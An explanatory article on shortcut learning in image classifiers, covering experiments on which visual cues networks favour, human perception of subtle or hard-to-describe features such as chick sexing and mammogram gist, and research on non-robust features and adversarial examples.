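# Shortcut learning from visual features that people cannot put into words

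## What a shortcut is and why a model learns one

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves a task using a rule that works on its training data but relies on something other than what its designers intended. Many of the best-documented cases come from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Some classifiers recognise cows reliably on pasture but fail on a cow at the beach, because their rule depends on the grass. A person who suspects this can look at the pictures and say what went wrong. This is much harder when the model relies on a visual difference that people do not see, do not notice, or see but cannot describe.

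A *cue* is any measurable property of an image that helps predict its label, whether or not people can perceive it. The *intended feature* is the property the designers want the model to use, such as an animal's shape or the disease itself. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but relies on a cue other than the intended feature.

### How a classifier learns

Engineers start with a large collection of images and label each one with the right answer. The classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns pixel values into a probability for every category. Those probabilities depend on the network's parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random, so its first answers are no better than guesses.

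Training repeats one step many times. The network processes a batch of images, and a formula called the loss measures how far its probabilities are from the labels. An optimiser then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when the network makes a confident mistake and p is 0.01.

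A large network can memorise its training images, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Engineers therefore set aside a random portion of the labelled images and test the trained network on those. If it does well on the training images but badly on the held-out ones, it has overfitted. A network that does well on both has learned some rule that works on new images from the same source.

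Neither number is enough to tell which rule the network has learned. The loss depends only on the probabilities and the labels, so a rule that uses the animal's shape and a rule that uses the background have the same loss if they give the same probabilities on every training image. The held-out images do not help, because they come from the same source and have the same pairing of shape and background. To tell the two rules apart, someone has to find or make an image on which they give different probabilities.

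### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small example. The training set had 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. Shape and position therefore each predicted the label perfectly. A network could also tell the two apart by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

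They then trained a network of three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and also sorted new images of the same kind well. They then drew 2,000 further images with stars and moons placed anywhere on the canvas. Accuracy dropped to 51.0%, about chance level, because the network had learned where stars appear but nothing usable about how they look.

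An *i.i.d.* test, short for "independent and identically distributed", uses images drawn in the same way as the training images. An *out-of-distribution* test uses images that differ systematically from the training images, and this difference is called a *distribution shift*. For shortcuts, the shift that matters is usually a change in how a cue relates to the label, as when position stops predicting "star" in this example. Geirhos and colleagues use the two tests to sort decision rules. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training data. Some overfit, meaning that they fit the training data but fail the i.i.d. test. Shortcuts pass the i.i.d. test but fail out of distribution, where the intended rule still works.

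The definition depends on which rule someone intended the model to learn, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this choice is subjective. Nothing in the 4,000 images marks shape as the right answer and position as the wrong one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no shared formal definition.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the same images. This kind of network slides small filters across the whole picture and, in this design, averages their responses at the end. Averaging discards most of the information about where a shape was, so the network could not learn the position rule. It scored 100% on both the training images and the shifted ones. The data and the loss were the same for both networks, so the difference came from the architecture. However, people can choose this remedy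 only if they already know that position is the problem.

### Why one cue wins over another

In The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), a plain-language version of the paper, some of the same researchers remark that position and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer either. That is right about the loss. It turns out to be wrong about networks, which settle on some cues far more often than on others. ("Prefer" is the field's word, and means only that training keeps ending in a network that relies on that cue.)

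The clearest evidence comes from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), which adapts a card-sorting test from neuroscience. The images show simple drawn shapes on a black background, and several cues vary together. In the training set, every object of class 1 has one size, one shape and one colour, every object of class 2 has another of each, and so on. A network can therefore score 100% by using any single cue. Scimeca and colleagues call this a diagonal data set, because the training images occupy only the diagonal of the grid of all possible cue combinations.

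The test uses the rest of the grid, which holds the combinations of cues that did not appear in training. Suppose that small objects belonged to class 1 in training, triangles to class 2 and blue objects to class 3. If the trained network assigns a small blue triangle to class 1, it is relying on size. Class 2 would indicate shape, and class 3 colour. Over many such images, the share of answers that agree with a given cue measures how far the network relies on it. With three classes, a network that uses only colour will agree with colour 100% of the time and with every other cue 33.3% of the time, by chance.

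Scimeca and colleagues ran this experiment with four cues and three quite different architectures: a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. They trained each ten times from different random starting points. Colour was the dominant cue in all three, with agreement near 100%. The fully connected network and the transformer used only colour. The convolutional network also learned some of the other cues, in the order scale, shape, orientation. When the experimenters removed colour from the predictive cues, scale became dominant and the order of the rest did not change.

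On photographs of faces, no single cue dominated to the same degree, but the ranking of the three cues was again stable, with ethnicity first, then gender, then age. Anyone who trains a classifier on faces therefore cannot safely assume that it will rely on the attribute in the label.

Scimeca and colleagues propose that the winning cues are the simple ones, in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. This length can't be computed, so they instead counted the parameters in the smallest network that could learn each cue with under 1% error on the training set. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 could not learn orientation to that standard. This ranking matches the order in which networks favour the cues. The researchers suggest that simple rules occupy far more of the space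 of possible parameter settings than complex ones do, so an optimiser starting from a random point is more likely to end at a simple rule. Consistent with this, when they disturbed the parameters of a network that relied on shape and retrained it, it shifted towards colour as the disturbances grew. A network that relied on colour returned to it even after large disturbances.

A weakness of the stand-in is that it measures how easily one family of convolutional networks learns a cue, which comes close to restating what it should explain. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) approached the cause differently, by examining untrained networks. A simple classifier could already identify colour from the networks' internal activity most accurately, then shape, then texture, so the architecture alone gives some cues a head start.

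Both experiments on cue choice described so far made the competing cues equally reliable, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies reliability and separates a cue's *predictivity*, the share of images on which it gives the right label, from its *availability*, the ease with which a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image held a circle and a square, and the colour of each hinted at the label. When the circle was larger, a standard convolutional network relied on its colour more than an optimal statistical classifier would, even where the square's colour predicted the label better. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and added depth increased it.

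The same experimenters found the effect in pictures of birds against land or water. As they made the background a better predictor of the label, the network's accuracy on birds against a mismatched background fell much faster than the statistics justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy. Backgrounds fill most of a photograph, which partly explains why so many known shortcuts are backgrounds.

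Whether more data cures the problem, for instance by including cows on beaches, depends on the cue, according to a newer account. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the labels in as few bits as possible. A rule takes L bits to state, plus an average of D extra bits per image because its predictions are imperfect, so the total for N images is L + N × D. A refined rule has a larger L but a smaller D than a crude one, so it gives the shorter description once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. To take invented figures, if the refined rule needs 1,000 more bits to state and saves 0.2 bits per image, it gives the shorter description once there are more than 5,000 images.

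Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. When the digits had a colour that loosely correlated with the label, networks moved from colour to shape as the training set grew. In a second version, the rightmost column of the image contained a hidden pattern of pixels that predicted the label very well, but only for a network that had memorised many arbitrary patterns. Here more data did harm, because networks relied on the digit's shape at moderate training set sizes but switched to the hidden patterns at large ones. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. As Marty and colleagues acknowledge, the task is artificial and its cues are neatly separable, whereas real networks blend cues and shift gradually. Still, the result is evidence that shortcuts need not be coarse or obvious,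 and that with enough examples a network can come to rely on an intricate cue that no person would think of.

### Cues with a name and cues without

A classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow behind them has learned a shortcut that people can see and describe. Once someone notices the snow, they can easily explain the problem to a colleague, who can then collect photos of wolves on grass. Another model recognised which hospital had taken an X-ray and used that to predict pneumonia. People could describe this shortcut at least partly, because one of the clues was a metal token visible on the scan.

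Every test described above depended on such knowledge. Geirhos and colleagues could scatter the stars because they knew that position was the rival cue. Scimeca and colleagues point out that their method does not require a cue to make sense to people, but it does require images labelled for that cue, and somebody or something has to supply the labels. Their own face experiment ran into this limit. None of the three labelled cues was enough to account for the networks' perfect score on images like the training set, and they suspected a further cue for which they had no label. (A mixture of the three could leave a similar trace, so the suspicion is only that.)

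Geirhos and colleagues also mention high-frequency patterns, fine variations from one pixel to the next, that help networks classify images and are almost invisible to the human eye. Other differences are plainly visible, but people still cannot describe them. An *unverbalisable cue* is one that people cannot describe well enough for another person to apply it from the description alone. The inspector recognises the snow as soon as someone points to it. If the cue is unverbalisable, a colleague can mark the exact region of the image that drives the model's answer, and the inspector may look at it and still be unable to describe the cue.

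## Four ways a visual feature can escape description

An inspector may look at the marked region and still be unable to describe the cue for any of four reasons. The difference may be too faint to see. It may be easy to see, but the inspector is attending to something else. The inspector may already be able to sort the images correctly without knowing how. Or an accurate description may be possible in principle but run to thousands of clauses or need words that no language has. A simple experiment can partly distinguish these cases.

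| Kind of cue | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | The difference is too small for people to perceive | People have to choose between images that differ only in the cue, with unlimited time, and do no better than chance |
| Overlooked | People could see the difference but attend to something else | People fail to find the cue alone, but can sort images once someone tells them the rule |
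| Tacit | People sort by the cue but cannot say what it is | People sort new images well, but a stranger who has only their explanation cannot |
| Unwieldy | An adequate description is too long, or the words for it do not exist | A computer can follow the full rule, or people can learn the cue from examples, but no short text enables a reader to sort |

### Differences too small to see

People are unreliable judges of what they can see. Someone who reports no difference between two pictures may still pick the right one more often than chance when required to choose. A test of whether a cue is invisible therefore has to use forced choices rather than people's reports.

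The *adversarial perturbation* used to be the standard example of an image change that affects networks but not people. To make one, an experimenter takes a trained network and a photograph, computes which way to shift each pixel's value to make a wrong answer more probable, and shifts all the pixels slightly. A limit, usually written ε, caps how far any pixel's value can move on its scale of 0 to 255. The network may then classify a photograph of an elephant as a clock, while a person still sees an elephant with at most a little noise.

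Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether people are immune. In one experiment, 389 online participants saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to pick the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. With ε at 2, under 1% of the scale, they chose in the direction of the alteration on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the alterations did so on 85.3%. People's bias grew with the size of the change and averaged about six percentage points over the four sizes tested, from 2 to 16.

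An effect of two points is easy to distrust, but the design rules out the most obvious objection, that participants simply picked the more distorted copy. If they had, the same pair would not have drawn different answers to the two questions.

In earlier work, Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often tell how a machine will misread adversarial images, including photographs in which only 2% of the pixels are altered. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly across participants and images. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and from the short list of answers on offer, and agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for these. The changes to those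 images were also fairly easy to see. Veerabadran and colleagues used much subtler changes, so their evidence about perception is better, although the effect they found is tiny.

An accuracy of 52% is close to useless for checking a classifier. If each judgement were independent and right 52% of the time, a majority vote would need about 1,700 judgements to be right 95% of the time. It seems better to treat invisibility as a matter of degree and ask whether people can sort images well enough to be useful. People may also improve with practice, which is one reason researchers have tried training them to tell sex from retinal photographs.

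A cue that people cannot see can still be easy to describe. For example, a reader told that "every eighth column of pixels is slightly brighter" in some images could sort them with the right software, but not by eye. Some of the traces that cameras leave in an image can be described this way, but non-robust features often have no such simple description. These are patterns that predict the label but that a change too small to notice can reverse.

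### Differences in plain view

People can also look at a perfectly reliable cue for hundreds of trials and learn nothing from it. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) built images from small coloured patches, grouped into segments that together formed a solid-looking figure. Participants had to learn by trial and error which of five categories each image belonged to, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The overall shape predicted the category, and so did one other feature, which differed between experiments: the position of a single coloured patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

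Test images shown between the training blocks revealed which feature each person relied on. In some, the segments were scattered across the canvas, so shape didn't help but the other feature still gave the answer.

When both features were perfectly reliable, the 25 participants in each experiment learned the shape and mostly ignored the other feature, scoring 20% to 24% on the scattered images. The exception was the colour of the whole figure, which about half of the participants used instead of shape. The experimenters then put a meaningful shape in only 80% of the training images and kept the other feature perfectly reliable. Participants still relied on shape and scored 18% to 24% on the scattered images, again except when the cue was the whole figure's colour.

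By contrast, a standard convolutional network came to rely almost entirely on the more predictive feature. Malhotra and colleagues tried to prevent this by first training the network on images designed to favour shape and then freezing 49 of its 50 layers. It still relied on the non-shape feature whenever that feature predicted the category better.

Two further experiments count against the obvious explanation, which is competition from shape, a feature people have spent a lifetime using. In one, no image had a meaningful shape. Participants learned the colour of the whole figure almost perfectly (98.7%) and the size of the patches partly (52.4%), but stayed at chance on the colour of a segment (21.5%) and the position of a patch (17.5%). The network learned all four. In the other, the experimenters told participants which kind of feature to look for, showed them two examples, extended the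 viewing time from one second to three and offered a larger bonus, but accuracy on segment colour and patch position remained at chance. Each group had only ten people, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but there was clearly no large one.

Malhotra and colleagues suspect that working memory limits people's ability to learn the rule. The network has no comparable limit, but a participant has to take in the colours of five segments, compare them with those of earlier images, and work out which colour goes with which category.

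A fair test for an overlooked cue gives people the complete rule. Directing the participants to the right kind of feature was not enough, but they still lacked half of the rule, because nobody had told them that, for example, a red segment means category 1. Given the complete rule, most people could presumably sort the images easily, since the segments are clearly visible. These cues are therefore probably easy to describe, even though people could not discover them. Anyone who studies a classifier's images hoping to notice a pattern faces the same limits.

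### Judgements that people cannot explain

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave this kind of skill its usual name, *tacit knowledge*. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was that people can pick an acquaintance's face out of a crowd at once without being able to say how. He also noted that witnesses who could not describe a face could still assemble a reasonable likeness by choosing noses, mouths and other features from a police collection of pictures.

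Sorting by sight does not require language. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, trained three macaques to drag pictures into one of two boxes according to a hidden rule, such as animate versus inanimate or mammal versus non-mammal. The monkeys reached about 90% on the animate rule within a few days and could apply it to kinds of object that had not appeared in training. They could also sort silhouettes, cartoons and greyscale pictures, so they probably did not depend on one cue such as colour or fur.

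In *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on the study, Wang notes that the monkeys failed to generalise the rule separating Eastern from Western objects, which people find easy but which requires cultural knowledge. Overall, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, and people more like networks trained on both images and language. A good deal of visual sorting is therefore possible without words, although the monkeys cannot report which features they used.

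Face recognition is the most familiar human case. In *Seeking Safety in Knowledge*, a lecture on the theory of knowledge, Nagel (2023) explains why this ability is hard to examine by introspection. The average adult can recognise roughly 5,000 faces, generally in less than a second. This requires both telling people apart and seeing that two very different photographs show the same person.

Nagel illustrates this with a study in which 20 British participants sorted 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities they did not know. None of them made two piles, and the median number of piles was between seven and eight. Almost all of the 20 Dutch participants, who knew the faces, sorted the photographs perfectly. Everyone had the same photographs, so the difference came from familiarity with the faces.

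According to Nagel, there is no general recipe for recognizing a face because every face varies in its own way with age, angle and expression. The visual system learns from exposure which range of appearances belongs to each person, combining many dimensions at once. None of these steps involves anything that a person is conscious of and could report. Nagel takes much of this account from artificial networks and argues that human learning is similar in the relevant respects, which is plausible but is an inference from machines to people.

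Reading medical images is closer to what a classifier does. Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second can tell normal from abnormal better than chance, using an overall impression that researchers call the *gist*. In 2016 Karla Evans and colleagues reported that radiologists can do this even from the breast opposite the cancer, where there is no obvious local sign. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, extended this result to earlier mammograms from women whose cancer was found only at a later screening. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* suggests that texture across the breast may produce the impression.

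However, the signal is weak. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) again found that radiologists performed above chance and better than untrained observers, but unlimited viewing time gave the radiologists no consistent advantage over half a second.

A more serious difficulty is that radiologists' first impressions are inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave their half-second impressions of the same mammograms on two occasions. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect and 0.6 was the minimum acceptable level. Only 13 radiologists reached that level when their own two sets of impressions were compared, and agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. There may be no single cue to describe, and different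 radiologists may respond to different things. These experiments are good evidence that radiologists pick up something in half a second, but they did not test whether a well-written description of it would let a novice do the same.

Asking people to explain a judgement can also make it worse. In Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's 1990 experiment, participants watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery, and half of them then described the robber's appearance. When everyone later tried to identify him among eight photographs, those who had described him did worse, an effect called *verbal overshadowing*. A meta-analysis cited in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* supported the effect, and so did a large replication across many laboratories in 2014. In *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013) found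 it in children as well as adults. They also found no link between how accurately people described a face and how accurately they identified it.

*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* sets out two main explanations for verbal overshadowing. One is that the description creates a second, inaccurate record that interferes with the visual one. The other is that describing a face makes people concentrate on separate details, when recognition works better on the whole face. *Remembering Social Events* leans towards the second explanation and notes that the stored memory need not change.

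Under either explanation, it may still be possible to describe faces in words. The participants were describing a stranger they had seen for half a minute, and a skilled observer might have written something more useful. The effect is most likely where someone's perceptual skill exceeds their verbal skill, which suggests that a better vocabulary might help. An investigator who wants to know what an expert relies on would do better to record the expert's judgements before asking for an explanation.

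### Descriptions that are too long or lack the words

A cue is tacit when the person using it cannot put it into words, but somebody else might still find a short description of it. For faces, that seems doubtful given the history of attempts to program face recognition. Nagel recounts that engineers spent decades looking for a manageable set of facial measurements. One approach began with 27 facial landmarks but might have needed to track 100,000 sets of relationships among them, and it still performed worse than humans.

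FaceNet, a network from Google, reduces each face to 128 numbers. It was 99.63% accurate at judging whether two photographs showed the same person, on a set of photographs where people are about 97.5% accurate. Each number fits in a single byte, so the whole description of a face takes up only about as much space as one sentence of text.

FaceNet's code for a face would still be useless to a reader, because its 128 dimensions do not correspond to anything with a name, such as the shape of a nose or the colour of an eye. To apply the code, the reader would have to calculate those numbers from a photograph, which FaceNet does using about 140 million parameters. A complete description would have to include those parameters, and they would make up almost all of its length.

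A visual feature can have a name and still escape description. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) explains that bird-watchers can identify a distant bird by its *jizz*, an overall look that they cannot break down into features. Experienced watchers can use the word to compare impressions, but a beginner who reads that a bird has the jizz of a marsh tit does not learn what to look for. Relying on jizz can also mislead experts. Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When the bird came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

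It is hard to show that a cue really is unwieldy, because one good short description would refute the claim. Even after many failed attempts to find one, people may have been looking in the wrong place.

### The case of the chick sexers

Chick sexing used to look like an ideal example of a skill beyond words. Egg producers want to separate females from males before spending money on feed. Professional sexers examine the rear end of a day-old chick for about half a second and can sort 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy. They take years to reach their best. Many say they have no idea how they decide, and Horsey reports one sexer as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

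Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what expert chick sexers were looking at. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each of 18 photographs. When they compared the circled areas, they noticed that a structure the size of a pinhead, the bead, bulged outwards in males and was flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. They then wrote a single instruction sheet, with small drawings, that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for, and that took about a minute to read.

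Novices classified 60.5% of the 18 photographs correctly before reading the instruction sheet and 84% afterwards. Novices who took the test twice without instruction went from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals averaged 72% on the same photographs, far below their usual standard, partly because the set was originally assembled to show rare and difficult types.

The instructed novices also made mistakes similar to those of the professionals. Across the photographs, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after it. This is better evidence that the sheet had captured much of what experts rely on than the rise in accuracy is.

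So people had said the feature could not be verbalised largely because nobody had yet described it properly. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of the five professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

Horsey argues more broadly that judgements that feel like a single impression still depend on separate cues. His main evidence comes from reading. When experimenters asked "Is it a flower?" and then showed the word "rows", which sounds like "rose", people often said yes, apparently because they had turned the letters into sounds without noticing. Readers process the parts of a word even when they believe they take in the whole word at a glance.

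The analogy with birds and chicks is suggestive, but a face, unlike writing, is not made of a small set of separate parts. Even if people do recognize faces by separate cues, there could be far too many to list.

Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that this cue was so easy to teach because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, and people are good at spotting such differences in kind. People are slow and inaccurate at judging differences of degree, such as how long or how sharply curved something is. Biederman and Shiffrar accept that some categories may offer no simple contrast, in which case people would have to compare each object with stored examples or weigh many cues together. If they are right, a patient investigator has a good chance of describing a cue that depends on a difference in kind, but a much poorer chance of describing one that combines dozens of small differences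 of degree.

Chick sexing has some of each. One professional counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of over 1,000. A one-page rule works for the common types, but people seem to need many pictures to learn the rare ones, which took up most of the long training. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that the instructed novices would score about 90% on photographs with the usual mix of common and rare types. Professionals do considerably better on live birds, partly because they can press on the bead and watch it move.

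### A test with a naive reader

A workable way to test whether a cue can be put into words is to give the description to someone who has never learned the task and see whether they can sort new images with it. The result should not depend on how confident anyone feels about the cue. The person must have only the description, because with labelled examples or feedback they may learn the cue by eye, and their success would be wrongly attributed to the description.

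The chick-sexing experiment comes close to meeting this standard. Its readers were novices and received no feedback, but the images were not new. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they used to test it, which is rather like scoring a classifier on its training images. The sheet also contained drawings, which can convey a shape that the text does not, as Polanyi's police pictures did for faces. The strict version of the test allows only words, but a version with drawings is still useful if the experimenter reports that drawings were included.

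Limits on the description's length and the reader's tools must be set in advance. Without a cap on length, a printout of a network's parameters would count as a description. Many invisible cues can be described, but only if the reader may use software. The readers' score must also be compared with the score of similar readers who have no description and with that of the person or model whose cue is supposedly being described. If a description raises readers' scores from 50% to 65% when the model scores 95%, it has conveyed some of the cue but not most of it.

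A reader can score well without relying on the same cue as the model. The instruction sheet also mentioned that male genitals are usually larger, so a novice could have done fairly well by judging size and ignoring shape. Comparing mistakes image by image, as Biederman and Shiffrar did, gives some protection against this. A poor score is evidence only against the description that the reader received. A novice given only the sexers' talk of intuition would also have failed at chick sexing.

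## Patterns in the pixels that people do not see

A reader can only test a written description, and people often cannot describe patterns too faint to see. The evidence that such patterns exist and that networks rely on them comes from experiments on the networks themselves. The best-known experiments are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

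Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples, which are images with an adversarial perturbation, as flaws in the network or accidents of the training data. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of these perturbations work because they change patterns that also predict the label in ordinary photographs. In the forced-choice experiments, people barely responded to changes of this size.

### Features that a tiny change can reverse

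Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature f is any rule that turns an image x into a number. It may measure something people can name, such as how furry an animal looks, or be an arbitrary sum over the pixels. To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data set.

A feature is *ρ-useful* if

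E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images. In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is also *γ-robustly useful* if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where the minimum runs over every small alteration δ that the rules allow. A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails this second condition even with γ set to 0. Someone who chooses the alterations can therefore make it point to the wrong class on average.

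An invented example shows how a feature can be useful and yet easy to reverse. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels that vary independently, and each pixel is slightly brighter in class +1, by a fiftieth of its standard deviation. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the sum of all 10,000 is much better, because the class difference grows with the number of pixels while random variation grows only with its square root. The sums for the two classes end up two standard deviations apart, enough to classify 84% of images correctly, and E[y · f(x)] is about 0.71. Shifting every pixel by that same fiftieth towards the other class would be too small a change for a person to notice, but the sum would then give the wrong answer for 84% of images and E[y · f(x)] would drop to −0.71.

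Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between furriness and a faint sum of this kind, since either lowers the loss. *Adversarial training* instead searches at each step for the small alteration to an image that raises the loss the most, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the altered image. A network that relies on non-robust features does badly on these altered images, so it learns to rely mainly on other features.

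### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs by building a training set in which almost nothing else was useful. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a new class. In one version of the experiment they picked it at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every image of one class went to the same new class.
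3. They altered the photograph slightly until the trained network assigned it to the new class. The limit on the alteration, if spread evenly over the image, comes to about 0.9% of the brightness range for each value.
4. They replaced the correct label with the new class.
5. They trained a fresh network on these relabelled images alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

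The labels in the new training set look wrong to a person, who might see a dog labelled as a cat. Yet the network trained on these randomly relabelled images classified 63.3% of the normal test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original set.

The fixed rule is a harder test. If every dog is labelled "cat", the visible dog is a perfect clue to the training label, and a network that learns to use it will get normal photographs wrong. The network still scored 43.7%, so it had learned a good deal from the faint patterns even though it could have relied entirely on the easily visible objects during training.

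Ilyas and colleagues repeated both versions on nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in the nine groups are dog breeds.

A control experiment used an adversarially trained network to produce the alterations. Changes this small do not alter such a network's answer, so the altered images should contain no useful pattern for the new class. As expected, networks trained on these images did poorly on normal photographs.

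The results also help explain why adversarial alterations *transfer*, meaning that an alteration computed for one network often fools another with a different architecture. If the patterns are in the photographs, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. Alterations made for the first network were most likely to fool the architectures that learned most from these images.

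In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. To make each new image, they started from an unrelated photograph, adjusted it until an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the target photograph, and gave it the target's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images scored 85.4% on normal photographs and 48.2% under small adversarial alterations, compared with 4.5% under the same alterations after ordinary training on the original set. How easily a network can be fooled therefore depends partly on the features in its training set.

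### Objections and replies

The claims drew enough attention that Distill, an online journal, published a set of comments and replies, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows how to construct adversarial examples that exploit errors in one classifier and reflect no pattern in the data. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept the result and note that they never claimed a single cause for all adversarial examples. They also take it as support for their view, since alterations that contain no real pattern should neither transfer nor teach another network anything. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes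 attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of network weights.

A second objection is that the alterations might contain faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version of the experiment. This matters much less in the fixed-rule version, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong class, so a network that used them would lose accuracy. The 43.7% accuracy in that version is therefore the safer of the two CIFAR-10 results.

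*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also points out that a feature can meet the formal definition without containing any faint predictive pattern. For instance, the sum of a robust feature and a useless one that is very easy to change would predict the label because of the robust part, but would be fragile because of the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but argue that their experiment rules it out as the explanation. If the alterations had changed only useless components, a network trained on the altered images would have learned nothing that applied to normal photographs.

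In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it too generalised to the original test images. He concluded that the relabelling experiment is one case of learning from another model's errors. Such errors are informative because a dog that a trained network mistakes for a cat probably has something catlike about it. This makes it less impressive that a network can learn from wrong labels. However, in the random version of the original experiment, the experimenters chose the new class at random before altering the image, so only the small alteration could connect the image with its label.

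In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) and *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that the features may be predictive but asks what they are. Some could be properties of the world that people have not yet studied. Others could be artefacts, by-products of how a network processes its input. A lens flare, for example, misleads anyone who takes it for an object in the scene, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner argues that no comparable theory exists for deep networks. The transfer between architectures is some evidence that the patterns are more than a quirk of one network, although networks with similar training could share their quirks.

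Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised training, which uses labels. They made some image sets with only robust features and others with only non-robust features, using features taken from supervised networks. They then trained new networks on these sets in four ways, one supervised and three without labels. Of the three, contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered versions of the same image, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. Finally, they measured how well a simple classifier could sort images using what each network had learned, and divided this by the classifier's performance when the network had been trained the same way on natural images.

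On a set of small ImageNet photographs, non-robust features scored 0.645 after supervised training, 0.141 after diffusion training and 0.074 after contrastive learning. Robust features scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775, in the same order. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, much like an arbitrary mark added to every image of a class.

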